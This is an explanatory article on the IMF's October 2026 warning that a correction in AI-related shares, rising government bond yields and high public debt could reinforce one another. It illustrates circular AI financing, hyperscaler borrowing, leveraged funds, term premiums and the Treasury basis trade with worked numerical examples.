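# The IMF's October 2026 warning: how a fall in AI shares, rising government bond yields and public debt could worsen one another

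## What the IMF said in October 2026

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) is an organisation of 191 countries that lends to governments and monitors the world economy. Every spring and autumn, its staff publish reports on growth, financial markets and public finances. In the autumn 2026 reports, published around the time of the IMF and World Bank annual meetings in Bangkok, the IMF warned of two main risks. The first was a marked fall in the prices of shares and other assets whose value depends on AI profits, usually called an "AI correction". The second was a further rise in government bond yields, the yearly return an investor earns by buying a government bond at today's price. Either event could shake the financial system at a time when high public debt leaves governments little room to limit the damage.

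### Three publications

The IMF's warning is spread across several documents. Its core is in the *Global Financial Stability Report, October 2026* (2026), in which IMF staff assess the world's markets, banks and other financial firms and look for weaknesses that could spread through the system. A chapter on hedge funds came out on 6 October, one on tokenization (recording the ownership of assets as digital tokens) on 8 October, and the chapter most relevant here, "Beneath the Resilience: Rising Risks, Unresolved Vulnerabilities", on 13 October. The same day, IMF officials Vamvakidis and Wu (2026) summarised the argument in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*.

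The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) is its forecasting report, also dated 13 October. It contributed the growth and oil price figures, a scenario for trouble in commodity and bond markets, and an account of what could push growth below the forecast. One such risk is a reassessment of AI's profitability. The Yicai journalist 后 (2026) reports in *IMF：全球经济增速较去年下调至3.1%，通胀风险重燃* that the IMF's economists think this could cut investment sharply and set off a fall in share prices. Financial conditions would then tighten, making it harder and more expensive to raise money, and countries that supply the technology industry would suffer too. The same discussion lists weak public finances as a further drag on growth.

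Rodrigo Valdes, who heads the IMF's Fiscal Affairs Department, presented the Fiscal Monitor, the IMF's report on government revenue, spending and debt, on 14 October. Its title, *Taxing Better to Boost Growth*, reflects the analytical part, which is about the design of taxes, but the report also contains a warning about bond markets. The IMF projects that global public debt will pass 100 percent of global GDP before 2030, according to Xinhua's *IMF official highlights mounting global fiscal challenges* (2026), while interest rates on that debt, after inflation, remain above their pre-pandemic level. In the release from the IMF (2026), Valdes said that "a proper reaction is largely absent in many countries".

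The three reports have different authors and focus on different risks, but their October 2025 editions all drew on one database of projections (IMF, *Fiscal Monitor*, 2025). If the 2026 editions do too, a growth forecast that turns out too high makes the debt forecast too low.

### War, oil and the AI boom

The war in the Middle East is the background to the IMF's warning. The IMF's forecasts assumed an average oil price of $95.74 a barrel in 2026 and $87.39 in 2027. The 2026 price is nearly 41 percent higher than the year before, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). More expensive energy raises prices generally, and the IMF expects global inflation of 4.7 percent in 2026 and 4.1 percent in 2027.

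After a shock of that size, the IMF's growth forecast could have been much worse. The IMF expects the world economy to grow by 3.1 percent in 2026, after 3.5 percent in 2025, and by 3.4 percent in 2027. The 2026 figure is slightly above July's forecast of 3.0 percent and the same as April's. Lawder (2026), in *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*, attributes the improvement largely to heavy investment in AI infrastructure. Because of that spending, the IMF raised its forecasts for the advanced economies that build AI platforms and, above all, for countries that supply the hardware, such as South Korea, Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand.

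The AI boom that could end in a correction is also supporting the IMF's growth forecast. That support is uneven, with 32 countries now accounting for 95 percent of global growth, compared with 54 in April, ABC News reported. The forecast assumes that the surge in demand for AI will ease and that, by March, tankers will again be carrying oil and gas through the Strait of Hormuz. An AI correction would happen if investors found that they had counted on more demand than that.

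### What counts as a risk, and what makes it dangerous

In the stability report, the IMF named three near-term risks: a correction in AI shares, a sharp rise in government bond yields, and cyberattacks, which could disrupt payments and trading. Its staff chose them based on how likely each was to set off a shock and how much damage it could do in markets, according to a second Yicai article, *IMF：全球金融稳定面临三大风险，主权债收益率急剧上升* (后, 2026).

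That list does not include a government debt crisis, but the stability report discusses public debt in two other places. First, the IMF thinks a disorderly jump in yields is more likely because debt is high and governments must keep replacing old bonds with new ones. Second, in the policy advice, Vamvakidis and Wu put a sustainable path for debt first, ahead of limits on borrowing by financial firms. They also said that debt matters even if a shock starts elsewhere, because high debt, renewed inflation pressures and higher borrowing costs leave policymakers much less room than in the past to support the economy.

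The IMF also said that the risks do not necessarily threaten financial stability by themselves, as the Xinhua reporters 耿 and 刘 (2026), in *IMF呼吁采取行动防范三大金融稳定风险*, and 后 both report. They threaten the whole system if existing weaknesses, which the IMF calls vulnerabilities, amplify them until lenders can no longer supply credit normally. A fall in AI shares or a jump in yields is a trigger, and the vulnerabilities determine how far the damage spreads. They include hedge funds that have borrowed heavily and crowded into the same trades, and insurers and pension funds that hold more assets they could not sell quickly.

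The IMF also judged that several conditions could soften a shock: the main banks and companies have strong finances, households in many countries owe less than they did a few years ago, and money is still fairly easy to raise.

This makes the warning conditional, and harder to refute than a forecast. AI shares could lose a third of their value next year without proving the IMF right or wrong. That would depend on whether the investors who had borrowed to buy them went bankrupt, and whether their lenders then lent less to everyone else.

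### Prices, yields and borrowed money

A bond is a loan with a fixed schedule of payments. Take a 10-year government bond with a face value of $1,000 that pays 4 percent, which means $40 a year and the $1,000 back at the end. As long as investors are content with 4 percent, it sells for $1,000. Now suppose that yields reach 5 percent, so that a new bond of the same length pays $50 a year. Nobody will give $1,000 for the old one any more. Its price has to fall until a buyer at the lower price also earns 5 percent a year, and that price is the sum of the remaining payments, each scaled down at 5 percent for every year of waiting:

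$40/1.05 + $40/1.05² + … + $40/1.05¹⁰ + $1,000/1.05¹⁰ ≈ $923

The holder has lost about 7.7 percent, and the same fall in price gives a new buyer a higher yield. The government still pays $40 a year on the old bond and pays the higher rate only when it borrows again.

Between February and September 2026, the average 10-year government bond yield of the Group of Seven large advanced economies rose by a little more than one percentage point, to its highest level in nearly two decades, according to *Rising Sovereign Yields Raise the Fiscal Stakes* (Dabla-Norris and Valdes, 2026).

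A 7.7 percent loss is unpleasant but manageable for an investor who owns the bonds outright. It is more serious for an investor who uses leverage, which means borrowing money to hold more assets than one's own capital would buy. Suppose a fund buys $100 of bonds with $10 of its own money and $90 of borrowed money. The same fall in price loses it $7.70, or 77 percent of its own money. Its lender now has very little protection left and may demand more security or early repayment. If it does, the fund has to sell bonds into a falling market, which pushes the price down further and hurts other leveraged holders. This is what the IMF means by amplification, in which borrowing worsens the effects of a modest change in yields.

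Shares have no fixed payments, so their price depends on the profits investors expect and on the discount rate, which investors use to convert future profits into a value today. Investors often judge how highly a company is valued by dividing its total market value by its yearly profit. A company that is worth $3 trillion and earns $100 billion a year trades at 30 times its profit. If investors become willing to pay only 20 times its profit, the shares lose a third of their value, even though the company earns as much as before. This might happen because investors expect profits to grow more slowly, or because government bonds, which are safer, now pay more.

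The usual measure of government debt is the debt ratio, which is public debt divided by a year's GDP. At 100 percent, a government owes as much as its economy produces in a year. Reaching that level does not necessarily cause a crisis, because the government does not have to repay the debt in a year, and Japan has had a far higher ratio for a long time. The ratio rises when debt grows faster than the economy, and a slump can raise it even without new borrowing, because GDP shrinks. Dabla-Norris and Valdes note that global public debt last stood at 100 percent of GDP just after the Second World War. In its April Fiscal Monitor, the IMF (2026) had projected a return to that level in 2029, a year earlier than it had projected in April 2025.

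### How the warning grew

The IMF had been worrying about AI shares and government bonds for at least a year before it linked the two. Its *Global Financial Stability Report, October 2025* (2025) warned of both stretched asset prices and growing pressure in government bond markets, but connected them only through the financial system, where a fall in asset prices or a jump in yields could strain banks and investment funds. Enthusiasm for the largest AI companies had concentrated the stock market to a historic degree, with the risk of a "sudden, sharp correction", as quoted in Pakistan Today's *IMF warns of rising odds of ‘disorderly’ global market correction*. In January 2026 the IMF raised its growth forecast for the year to 3.3 percent and counted an AI-driven market correction among the dangers to it. The Express Tribune's *IMF forecasts 2026 global GDP growth at 3.3%* lists that danger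 next to trade disputes, and its summary of the risks doesn't link it to government bonds. By April the war had begun, and the executive summary of that month's stability report, the IMF's *Global Financial Markets Confront the War in the Middle East*, treated bonds and AI as separate channels. It listed rising debt and more volatile yields first and a slowdown in AI investment fifth, with an effect on financial stability that the IMF then thought modest. The last item linked bonds to shares in general, since the two had begun to fall together in downturns and a further shock could force leveraged investors to sell both. In the first chapter the IMF took the joint fall as a sign that long government bonds were losing their old role as a safe haven. The IMF first tied bonds to AI in both directions in October 2026. Vamvakidis and Wu wrote that higher yields could depress the value of AI-related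 assets, and 后 reports the IMF's view that the surge in AI companies' borrowing may compete with government bonds for investors' money.

### The links

Four links determine whether a fall in AI shares, rising government bond yields and public debt would worsen one another. The IMF states some of these links more firmly than others.

- Yields to AI shares: higher yields raise the discount rate and so reduce what investors will pay for future AI profits. The IMF states this.
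- AI borrowing to yields: AI companies and governments sell bonds to some of the same investors, who may ask for higher yields to absorb them all. The IMF states this as a possibility.
- Yields to public debt: governments replace maturing bonds at higher rates, and interest takes up more of their budgets. The IMF states this too, and Dabla-Norris and Valdes add that high debt in turn makes yields more sensitive to news about public finances.
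- An AI correction to public finances: Vamvakidis warned that a correction could reduce wealth and investment, as Hedgeweek's *IMF warns of AI correction and rising bond yields* relates. Damage to government budgets is an implication of that warning, and the step from lower profits and share prices to lower tax revenue is standard economics. The link could also run the other way for a while, if frightened investors buy government bonds and bring yields down.

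## How a fall in AI shares could start and spread

The IMF thinks the prices of AI-related assets could fall if AI investment or profits weaken, or don't last as long as investors had assumed, according to 金融界's *IMF报告称，AI资产调整、主权债收益率急剧上升和网络威胁构成三大突出风险* (2026), a summary of the October stability report. The summary adds that court rulings on AI could also hurt markets.

Most of the price of a fast-growing company is payment for profits many years away, so even a small change in expectations can move the price a long way. Suppose a company will earn $100 billion next year and pay all of it out to shareholders. They want a return of 8 percent a year and expect profits to grow by 5 percent a year indefinitely. The standard formula for a growing stream of payments puts the company's value at

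$100 billion / (0.08 − 0.05) ≈ $3.3 trillion

If they come to expect 4 percent growth instead, the value is $100 billion / (0.08 − 0.04) = $2.5 trillion. The company has lost a quarter of its value, although it will still earn $100 billion next year.

### The IMF's reason for calm

The companies at the centre of the AI industry have been profitable so far, and 金融界 reports that the IMF thinks this has eased the pressure on AI share valuations. In April 2026 the IMF examined the finances of 73 firms, including builders, power suppliers, chip designers and cloud companies. It found no serious weakness in the core firms, but some smaller operators and energy suppliers were more sensitive to the cost of growing quickly. The core includes the hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies that build most AI data centres. The IMF counts ten: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle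 in the United States, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent in China.

These profits are real, but they depend partly on the investment boom. Under ordinary accounting, when a hyperscaler buys $70 billion of chips, the chipmaker records the full amount as revenue straight away. The hyperscaler expects the chips to last seven years, so it deducts only $10 billion a year from its profits. While the buying goes on, the two companies together look very profitable. If the buying stops, the chipmaker loses that revenue, while the hyperscaler must keep deducting $10 billion a year for the rest of the seven years.

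The IMF said in April that builders, power producers, chip designers and software firms all rely on the hyperscalers' investment, so a slowdown in that investment could cut the revenue and market value of all of them at once. The IMF cited forecasts that put AI investment at $3.4 trillion by 2029, with 70 percent of it coming from hyperscalers.

### Deals that go in a circle

Some AI suppliers also make circular financing deals, in which they invest in or lend to customers that commit to buy from them. The IMF reviewed 14 such deals that companies had disclosed since 2023. *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction* (Stan, 2026) reports that investors, mostly hyperscalers, put about $300 billion of equity into financially weaker AI firms, alongside $650 billion of debt, and secured $1.4 trillion of future revenue in return.

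A hypothetical deal in the same proportions shows what can go wrong. A chipmaker pays $3 billion for a tenth of an AI developer, valuing the developer at $30 billion. Lenders provide another $6.5 billion, secured by the developer's chips. The developer commits to buy $14 billion of chips from the chipmaker over five years. It has raised $9.5 billion, so the remaining $4.5 billion has to come from its customers or new investors.

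After two years the developer has bought $6 billion of chips, but its sales are half what it planned. It can afford $3 billion of the remaining $8 billion of orders and cancels the other $5 billion.

- **The chipmaker's expected revenue** falls by $5 billion.
- **Its stake in the developer** falls from $3 billion to $1.5 billion, because new investors will pay only half the old price for the developer's shares.
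- **The debt** becomes much less secure. The chips cost $6 billion, but they are two years old and other developers are selling theirs too. If the lenders could get $2 billion for them, repayment of the other $4.5 billion depends on a business with half the sales it expected.

Lenders then charge higher interest to AI developers that had no part in the deal, or refuse to lend to them, so those developers also order fewer chips.

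Because the chipmaker has a stake in this customer, it loses on its investment as well as losing the orders. If it had also provided some of the loan, it would lose on that too. The IMF calls this "wrong-way risk". Stan quotes it as saying that the investments lose value "precisely when future revenue streams tied to them are impaired". At a press briefing, Jason Wu, an assistant director at the IMF, called it a "triple whammy".

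In the real deals, the equity and debt total $950 billion. Even if the AI firms spent all of it on their $1.4 trillion of commitments, they would need another $450 billion from elsewhere. The firms that received the money owe about $320 billion of the debt themselves, Stan reports, and a handful of them hold most of the financing and have made most of the commitments. Trouble at one or two of these firms could therefore affect a large part of the $1.4 trillion.

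Suppliers in other industries also finance their customers. Carmakers, for example, lend to car buyers, which works as long as the buyers have their own incomes. The AI deals, however, risk making demand look stronger than it is. In April the IMF warned that firms in the circle could report inflated revenues, and noted that suppliers' market value had jumped after they announced deals with developers such as OpenAI. It also studied seven listed companies in the circle, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle. Their shares returned about 12 percent between early September and the end of December 2025, after IMF staff adjusted for movements in the wider market. The staff attributed 7 percentage points of that return to the shares pushing one another up. That estimate depends on their statistical model, but the same effect can also spread a fall in one company's shares to the others.

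### Companies that borrow to build

For most of the boom, hyperscalers paid for data centres out of their profits, but that has changed quickly. In March, *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, reported that borrowing pays for a growing share of their investment and that they issued more than $100 billion of bonds in 2025. In November the Bank of England estimated that their AI-related bond issuance would more than double in 2026, to over $305 billion. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), that is about 8 percent of all bonds from companies with investment-grade ratings, which are given to borrowers that are unlikely to default. The IMF's figure is 10 percent, up from less than 1 percent in 2024. It may be higher because it covers all the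 hyperscalers' bonds, while the Bank of England counted only those related to AI.

Hyperscalers are borrowing more, and sooner, than forecasters expected. In July 2025 analysts at Morgan Stanley, whose estimates the IMF reproduced in April, expected the world to spend $2.9 trillion on data centres through 2028. They thought hyperscalers' own cash would cover $1.4 trillion and private credit, meaning loans from investment funds and similar lenders, another $800 billion. They expected corporate bonds to provide only $200 billion over the whole period, which is less than the hyperscalers will issue in 2026 alone.

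The IMF's assessment also changed within six months. In April it wrote that hyperscalers' free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, was still high, and that their earnings had kept pace with their spending. By October, Stan reports, their free cash flow was falling fast and they increasingly needed to borrow.

A hyperscaler with large profits from advertising or software can slow its building and keep paying its lenders, but many smaller firms can't. These include "neoclouds", which mainly rent out AI chips and which the IMF describes as more indebted and less profitable than the hyperscalers. A neocloud that can't replace a maturing loan has to find cash elsewhere, perhaps by selling chips, data centres or new shares at a low price, or by cancelling orders. Each option hurts another AI company, by lowering the value of similar equipment that secures other loans or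 by cutting a supplier's revenue. The IMF says that heavily indebted firms could be weak links, while the details of how they would raise the cash are standard economics.

### If the chips wear out early

The IMF's April report also used a simplified scenario to examine what would happen to hyperscalers if their equipment lost its value sooner than they expect. Using the accounts of the ten hyperscalers, IMF staff calculated that they write off their buildings and equipment over about seven years on average. AI chips make up a large part of the cost, and better chips could make them obsolete within two years.

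The main calculation assumes an average life of three years instead of seven. At the end of 2025 the hyperscalers' buildings and equipment were worth 46 percent of their yearly revenue, so for every $100 of revenue they had $46 of assets to write off:

- over seven years: $46 / 7 ≈ $6.60 a year
- over three years: $46 / 3 ≈ $15.30 a year

The difference is nearly $9 for every $100 of revenue. This rough estimate is close to the IMF's result, a fall of more than 9 percentage points in the operating margin, which is profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue. The IMF then tested a harsher case in which the assets are worth as much as a year's revenue. Writing them off over three years would cost about $33 for every $100 of revenue, which would wipe out the margin.

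Next, the IMF assumed that the companies would borrow all the money they needed to replace the worn-out equipment, which would raise their debt from $800 billion to more than $1 trillion. To estimate how lenders would react, the staff used a standard model in which default becomes more likely as the value of a company's assets gets closer to that of its debts. The yearly cost of insuring the companies' debt against default, which starts between 0.2 and 1.6 percent, would rise by about 0.6 percentage points.

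That extra 0.6 percent on $1 trillion of debt would cost the companies $6 billion a year, which they could easily afford. The lower margin matters more, because investors value the shares according to profits. The three-year assumption is also severe, since the average covers buildings and power equipment that last far longer than chips, and old chips can still earn money on less demanding work. The IMF called obsolescence a business risk, not an immediate threat to financial stability.

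However, the calculation changes only how long the equipment lasts. It assumes that demand for AI holds up, but a real correction would probably reduce revenue too. Debt is also rising even if no chips wear out early. If hyperscalers issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026, their debt could approach $1 trillion by the end of the year, depending on how much they repay.

### Investors that borrow to buy shares

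Investors have also been borrowing to buy shares in these companies. The IMF's combined total for hedge funds' gross share positions and investors' margin loans, which are loans from brokers with shares as security, has grown since 2024 and now equals about 15 percent of the GDP of advanced economies, Stan reports. Gross positions include bets on falling prices as well as rising ones, so the total overstates what these investors would lose if AI shares fell. Hedge funds' gross assets, including those bought with borrowed money, grew from $3.9 trillion in early 2013 to $12.6 trillion in early 2026, according to IMF figures in *IMF paper warns of hedge fund risks* (Peck, 2026).

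Falling share prices can force these investors to sell, just as falling bond prices can force a leveraged bond fund to. Some funds have to sell even if no lender asks them to. These include leveraged exchange-traded funds, which anyone can buy on the stock exchange and which promise a multiple of the daily return on a share or an index. Suppose investors have put $100 million into a fund that promises twice the daily return on an AI company's shares. The fund needs $200 million of exposure to those shares. If the shares fall by 10 percent in a day, the fund loses $20 million. Its investors now have $80 million, so it needs only $160 million of exposure, but it still has $180 million. It must cut $20 million of exposure before the market closes. Such funds usually hold contracts with a broker instead of the shares themselves, in which case the broker sells the shares.

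These funds are small compared with the whole stock market, but they trade in the same direction at about the same time. When South Korea's main share index lost 12 percent in a single day early in the war, the funds reportedly made the fall worse. The IMF tested the effect with data from 2020 to 2025 on funds that track single companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and AMD. Shares with more leveraged-fund money tied to them moved more sharply, but mainly on days when the market was already under stress. On ordinary days the funds may have steadied prices, because other traders can predict their trades. So leveraged funds probably wouldn't start an AI correction, but they could speed one up.

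### From share prices to the economy

An AI correction would quickly reach the rest of the economy through lower investment. The IMF estimated that higher technology investment added about 0.3 percentage points to annualized US growth in the first three quarters of 2025. Investment adds to growth only while it is rising, so if companies spent the same amount on data centres next year as this year, the contribution would be zero, and if they spent less, it would be negative. If AI investment were 2 percent of GDP and fell by a quarter, that would directly take half a percentage point off growth, before counting any cuts in spending by construction workers and engineers.

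Part of the loss would fall on other countries, because data centres contain a lot of imported equipment. Hardware exporters such as South Korea and Malaysia would be among the first to suffer. Countries that host data centres could also lose foreign investment. According to United Nations figures that the IMF cited in April, AI and digital infrastructure attracted more than $270 billion of foreign investment in 2025, including $69 billion in France, $21 billion in South Korea, $10 billion in Brazil and $9 billion in Thailand.

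Households would feel poorer. The IMF is not very worried that they would default, partly because their wealth has grown in recent years. But it thinks a fall in share or house prices could make them spend less, and that poorer households would suffer disproportionately, even though richer people own most of the shares. One likely reason is that poorer households depend more on their wages, and some would lose their jobs when others spend less.

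The IMF's October summaries do not estimate how much a fall in shares would reduce household spending. Economists often estimate that people spend about three cents a year less for every dollar they lose on shares. On that estimate, if American households lost $10 trillion, they would spend about $300 billion a year less, or roughly 1 percent of US GDP. That would hurt the economy, but it would not cause a deep recession unless lenders also cut back.

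### Is this 2000 again?

People who worry about AI shares usually compare them with the technology shares of the late 1990s. Between March 2000 and October 2002, the Nasdaq Composite, a US index with many technology companies, fell 78 percent. The US recession that followed in 2001 was short and mild.

The largest AI companies today are among the most profitable in the world, whereas many internet companies of the late 1990s had no profits and little revenue. The losses and heavy debts are mostly at AI developers and neoclouds, but the profitable companies bear part of those losses because of the circular deals.

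In October 2025 the IMF found that a few companies made up a larger share of the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, than in the dot-com years, according to The Irish Times' *Stock market ‘concentration risk’ now higher than dot-com bubble period, IMF warns* (2025). The ten largest accounted for about 40 percent of the index, compared with a little over a quarter in 2000. Anyone who saves through an ordinary index fund is therefore heavily exposed to AI shares, even if they did not choose to be.

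The US stock market is also much bigger relative to the economy than it was in 2000. Shares were worth about one and a half times GDP at the peak that year, and more than twice GDP by the end of 2025. If the whole market fell by a third, investors would lose the equivalent of about 50 percent of GDP at the 2000 level and about 70 percent at the 2025 level, so a smaller percentage fall than in 2000 could do as much damage to household wealth.

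Internet start-ups had raised most of their money by selling shares, so when they failed, their shareholders took the losses and lenders lost little. The telephone and cable companies of that time are a closer match for today's data centre builders because they borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable. Equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel lent them money to buy the equipment, and when these customers failed, the equipment makers lost both the sales and the loans.

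### The case that there is no bubble

Those who see no bubble can point out that customers today are waiting for data centres, whereas most of the new cable went unused for years after 2000. In April the IMF reported that forecasters expected data centre leasing to reach a record in 2026, and that companies were renting space before it was built. Many places are short of electricity, and a new site can wait two to seven years for a grid connection. Vamvakidis and Wu also describe the earnings growth of the companies behind the boom as exceptional. Lenders seem confident too, since the IMF found that demand for hyperscalers' bonds was "very healthy".

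The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, describes repeated swings in investors' expectations about the future earnings of AI companies. Some of the resulting market moves were amplified, but they did not spread far from one market to another. If the financial system were as fragile as the IMF fears, these swings might have done more damage by now.

This is a strong case that AI has value, but the IMF doesn't claim otherwise. The evidence on demand is also less solid than it looks. Some data centre tenants pay their rent with money from circular deals, which the IMF warned in April can hide the true level of demand. It also noted that some of the early renting was speculative and that data centre use varies by region. Despite the calm markets, the Bank of England itself still thinks that trouble in one area is increasingly likely to spread, because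 AI financing has become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque".

Good profits also don't protect shareholders who paid too much. In March 2000 Cisco, which made the equipment that directs internet traffic, was briefly the most valuable company in the world. It was profitable, its customers were real, and people were right that the internet would need a lot of its equipment. But its market value was more than 100 times its yearly profit. Two years later its revenue was about the same as in 2000, and its shares had lost more than 80 percent of their value. They did not return to their 2000 peak until December 2025.

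## Why government bond yields rose and what could make the rise disorderly

Government bonds have already lost a lot of value, while a fall in AI shares is still only a possibility. The US 10-year yield passed 5 percent in mid-September, as Yicai reported at the time, and later fell back. It rose above 5 percent again on 1 December, which the mortgage-industry journalist Once (2026) links to stronger jobs data and a rebound in share prices in *10-year Treasury yield pushes back above 5%*. The next day it was 5.07 percent, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Yield Hits 5.07% as Nvidia Gains Fade After Hours* (2026).

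German yields are lower but have risen quickly too. The 10-year yield rose from about 2.85 percent in late June to 3.48 percent on 21 September, and was 3.25 percent on 4 December, according to 每日经济新闻's *德国10年期国债收益率下跌5个基点至3.25%* (2026). Some of the movement comes from abroad. dpa-AFX's *Deutsche Anleihen geben etwas nach* (2026) attributes the jump in German yields on 1 December mainly to good US economic data and talk of a US interest rate rise.

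The war in the Middle East can't explain the whole rise in yields, because those in Britain and Japan had been climbing well before it began. Britain's 10-year yield reached about 4.9 percent in January 2025, then its highest since 2008. Japan's passed 2 percent in December 2025, after the Bank of Japan had held it close to zero for years.

### What a 10-year yield is made of

An investor who wants to lend to a government for ten years can buy a 10-year bond, or buy a one-year bond and replace it every year. Suppose investors expect one-year bonds to pay 5 percent in each of the first two years, 4.5 percent in the third and 4 percent in the other seven, an average of 4.25 percent. If the 10-year bond yields 5 percent, the extra 0.75 percentage points are the term premium. It compensates investors for the risk that inflation or interest rates turn out higher than they expect while their money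 is tied up.

10-year yield ≈ average expected short-term rate + term premium

5% ≈ 4.25% + 0.75%

Economists can't observe expected short-term rates and the term premium separately, so they estimate them with surveys and statistical models, which often disagree. On 1 December the US two-year yield was 4.77 percent and the 10-year yield 4.98 percent, according to Morningstar's *U.S. Treasury Yields Rise Amid Wall Street Optimism, Fed Rate Hike Expectations* (2026). The term premium can be larger than this 0.21-point gap. If investors expect the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to raise rates now and cut them again in a few years, the average short-term rate they expect over ten years is well below 4.77 percent, and the premium is the difference between that average and the 10-year yield.

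The IMF thinks both parts of bond yields have risen since the war began. Expected short-term rates rose because higher energy prices raise inflation, and central banks usually respond by raising rates. By April, prices in financial markets implied that inflation over the next two years would be 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points higher than before the war, depending on the country. In some countries, investors stopped expecting rate cuts and started expecting increases. They still expect increases in the United States, where at the start of December they treated a quarter-point rise on 9 December as practically certain and expected at least three increases by the end of 2027.

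The IMF attributes the higher term premium mainly to renewed worry about lasting deficits and high debt, and to the many bonds governments will have to sell as a result. It also mentions competition from AI companies' bonds. In emerging markets, the premium may have risen partly because yields rose in richer countries. Dabla-Norris and Valdes put more weight on public finances than the summary of the stability report does, and call them central to the rise in yields.

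US bond auctions offer evidence that investors worry about government debt. In April the IMF looked at how far the US 10-year yield moved on days when the government auctioned long-term bonds. On the most turbulent tenth of those days, it moved by at least 0.11 percentage points from 2023 onwards, compared with 0.06 points in 2020–22. Investors still bid for about two and a half times as many 30-year bonds as were on offer, but the IMF concluded that they now require a higher yield to buy the same quantity.

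That comparison is weaker than it looks because in 2020 and 2021 the Federal Reserve kept short-term rates near zero and bought bonds heavily, which kept yields steadier on all days, not just auction days. Isolating the effect of the auctions would require comparing auction days with other days in the same period.

The IMF's comparison between countries is more convincing. Advanced economies with more government debt, excluding what their own central banks hold, have higher term premiums. They also have higher forward yields, the rates that today's bond prices imply for borrowing that starts several years from now. A war that raises inflation for a year or two should have little effect on those distant rates. Dabla-Norris and Valdes add that in the United States, such rates now react more strongly to forecasts of government debt than they used to.

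### A return to normal?

Vamvakidis and Wu suggest that yields may be moving back towards their levels before the 2008 financial crisis. In mid-2007 the US 10-year yield was a little above 5 percent, and the German yield was above 4.5 percent, well over its present level. Few people at the time thought such yields threatened the financial system. On this view, the unusual period was the decade and a half after the crisis, when central banks held short-term rates near zero and bought trillions of dollars of bonds.

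Part of the rise may be good news. Dabla-Norris and Valdes list stronger investment demand and higher expected growth linked to AI among its causes. When companies have many profitable projects, they compete for savings, which raises interest rates. A government can also afford a higher rate more easily if its economy grows faster, because it collects more tax.

Optimism about growth may explain some of the rise, but the timing doesn't fit very well. The average G7 yield climbed by more than a percentage point in the seven months when oil prices jumped, and the IMF expects the world economy to grow more slowly in 2026 than in 2025. Such optimism should also raise expected short-term rates more than the term premium, yet the IMF reportedly finds term premiums at the upper end of their historical range, especially in advanced economies.

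The US federal government also owes investors much more than it did in 2007, about 100 percent of GDP compared with about 35 percent, so the same 5 percent yield eventually costs it nearly three times as much relative to the economy.

Even so, most investors could cope with a return to the old yields if it took several years. The IMF is mainly concerned about a disorderly rise, in which some bondholders have to sell quickly, pushing up yields and forcing others to sell. That risk depends heavily on who owns the bonds.

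### Who owns the bonds now

For years, central banks bought government bonds to bring yields down, so high prices didn't deter them, and they had no lenders who could force them to sell. Since 2022, several have let bonds mature without replacing them or have sold some. If a government runs a deficit of $100 billion and its central bank lets $30 billion of its government bonds mature, other investors have to increase their holdings by $130 billion. Vamvakidis and Wu think this shift in ownership could make yields more volatile.

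Many of the investors replacing central banks as holders of government bonds are sensitive to price. A pension fund that needs long-term bonds to match its promised pensions may buy them whether they yield 4 percent or 5, whereas an investment fund compares them with other investments. In April the IMF classed investment funds, foreign investors and households as price-sensitive, and found that they held at least half of the government debt of the United States, the euro area, the United Kingdom and Japan.

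Such buyers can steady a market, because higher yields attract them. But a fund can't buy bonds, however cheap they look, if its investors are withdrawing their money. Governments also have to borrow from these buyers more often, because the debt they issue now matures sooner. Over the three years to April, the same four economies shortened the average life of the debt they issue by 0.1 to 2.6 years, largely to avoid paying the higher term premium.

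Hedge funds have also become important buyers of government bonds. They hold only about 5 percent of the assets of all nonbank financial institutions, according to Xinhua, but Peck reports that they doubled their exposure to government debt in three years. US government debt, known as Treasury securities, accounted for about two-thirds of that growth. Hedge funds' share of the Treasury market rose from about 4 percent in 2022 to 9 percent in 2025.

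Peck calculates from the IMF's data that hedge funds' assets of nearly $13 trillion include $7.7 trillion of borrowed money. That is roughly $1.50 of debt for every dollar of their own, but the ratio is closer to 50 to 1 in some government bond trades.

### The basis trade, step by step

Much of the growth in hedge funds' Treasury holdings comes from the cash-futures basis trade (Randall, 2026, *IMF warns bond yields face disorderly spike on debt and AI risks*). This trade makes money from small differences between the price of a Treasury bond and the price of a Treasury future, a contract to deliver a bond on a later date at a price agreed today.

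These differences exist partly because many asset managers like futures, which let them profit from a rise in bond prices without paying for the bonds up front. Their demand often makes futures slightly expensive compared with the bonds themselves. A hedge fund can take advantage of this in four steps:

1. It buys $1 billion of Treasury bonds.
2. It pays for them through repo, which is in effect a short loan with the bonds as security. The fund sells the bonds to a lender for $1 billion and agrees to buy them back the next day for slightly more. The difference is interest, say at 4.5 percent a year. The fund renews this loan every day.
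3. It sells futures, which commit it to deliver the bonds in 90 days for $1.012 billion, including the interest that has built up on them. It deposits $20 million of its own money at the futures exchange as margin, which protects the exchange if the fund can't pay its losses.
4. After 90 days it delivers the bonds, collects the $1.012 billion and repays the loan.

The formula in the IMF's *Online Annex 1.1 Basis Trade Profitability* (2026), which accompanied the April stability report, gives the yearly return. In simplified form:

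return = (delivery price − purchase price) / purchase price × 360 / days − repo rate

= (1.012 − 1) / 1 × 360 / 90 − 4.5%

= 4.8% − 4.5% = 0.3%

The trade would hardly be worthwhile without borrowing, because it returns only 0.3 percent a year. On $1 billion of bonds, that comes to $3 million, or 15 percent of the fund's own $20 million.

Nobody reports the total size of the trade. IMF staff estimated it at about $1 trillion, based on hedge funds' positions in Treasury futures and the volume of a kind of repo that the funds often use. The staff also found that the trade had become more profitable in late 2024 and 2025, which helps explain why it grew.

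### How a hedged trade can lose money

If yields rise, the fund's bonds lose value, but so do the futures it has sold. It can buy those futures back for less, so it gains roughly as much on them as it loses on the bonds. This makes the basis trade much safer than buying bonds with borrowed money alone. But the hedge fixes only the price on the delivery date, so the fund could still fail before then.

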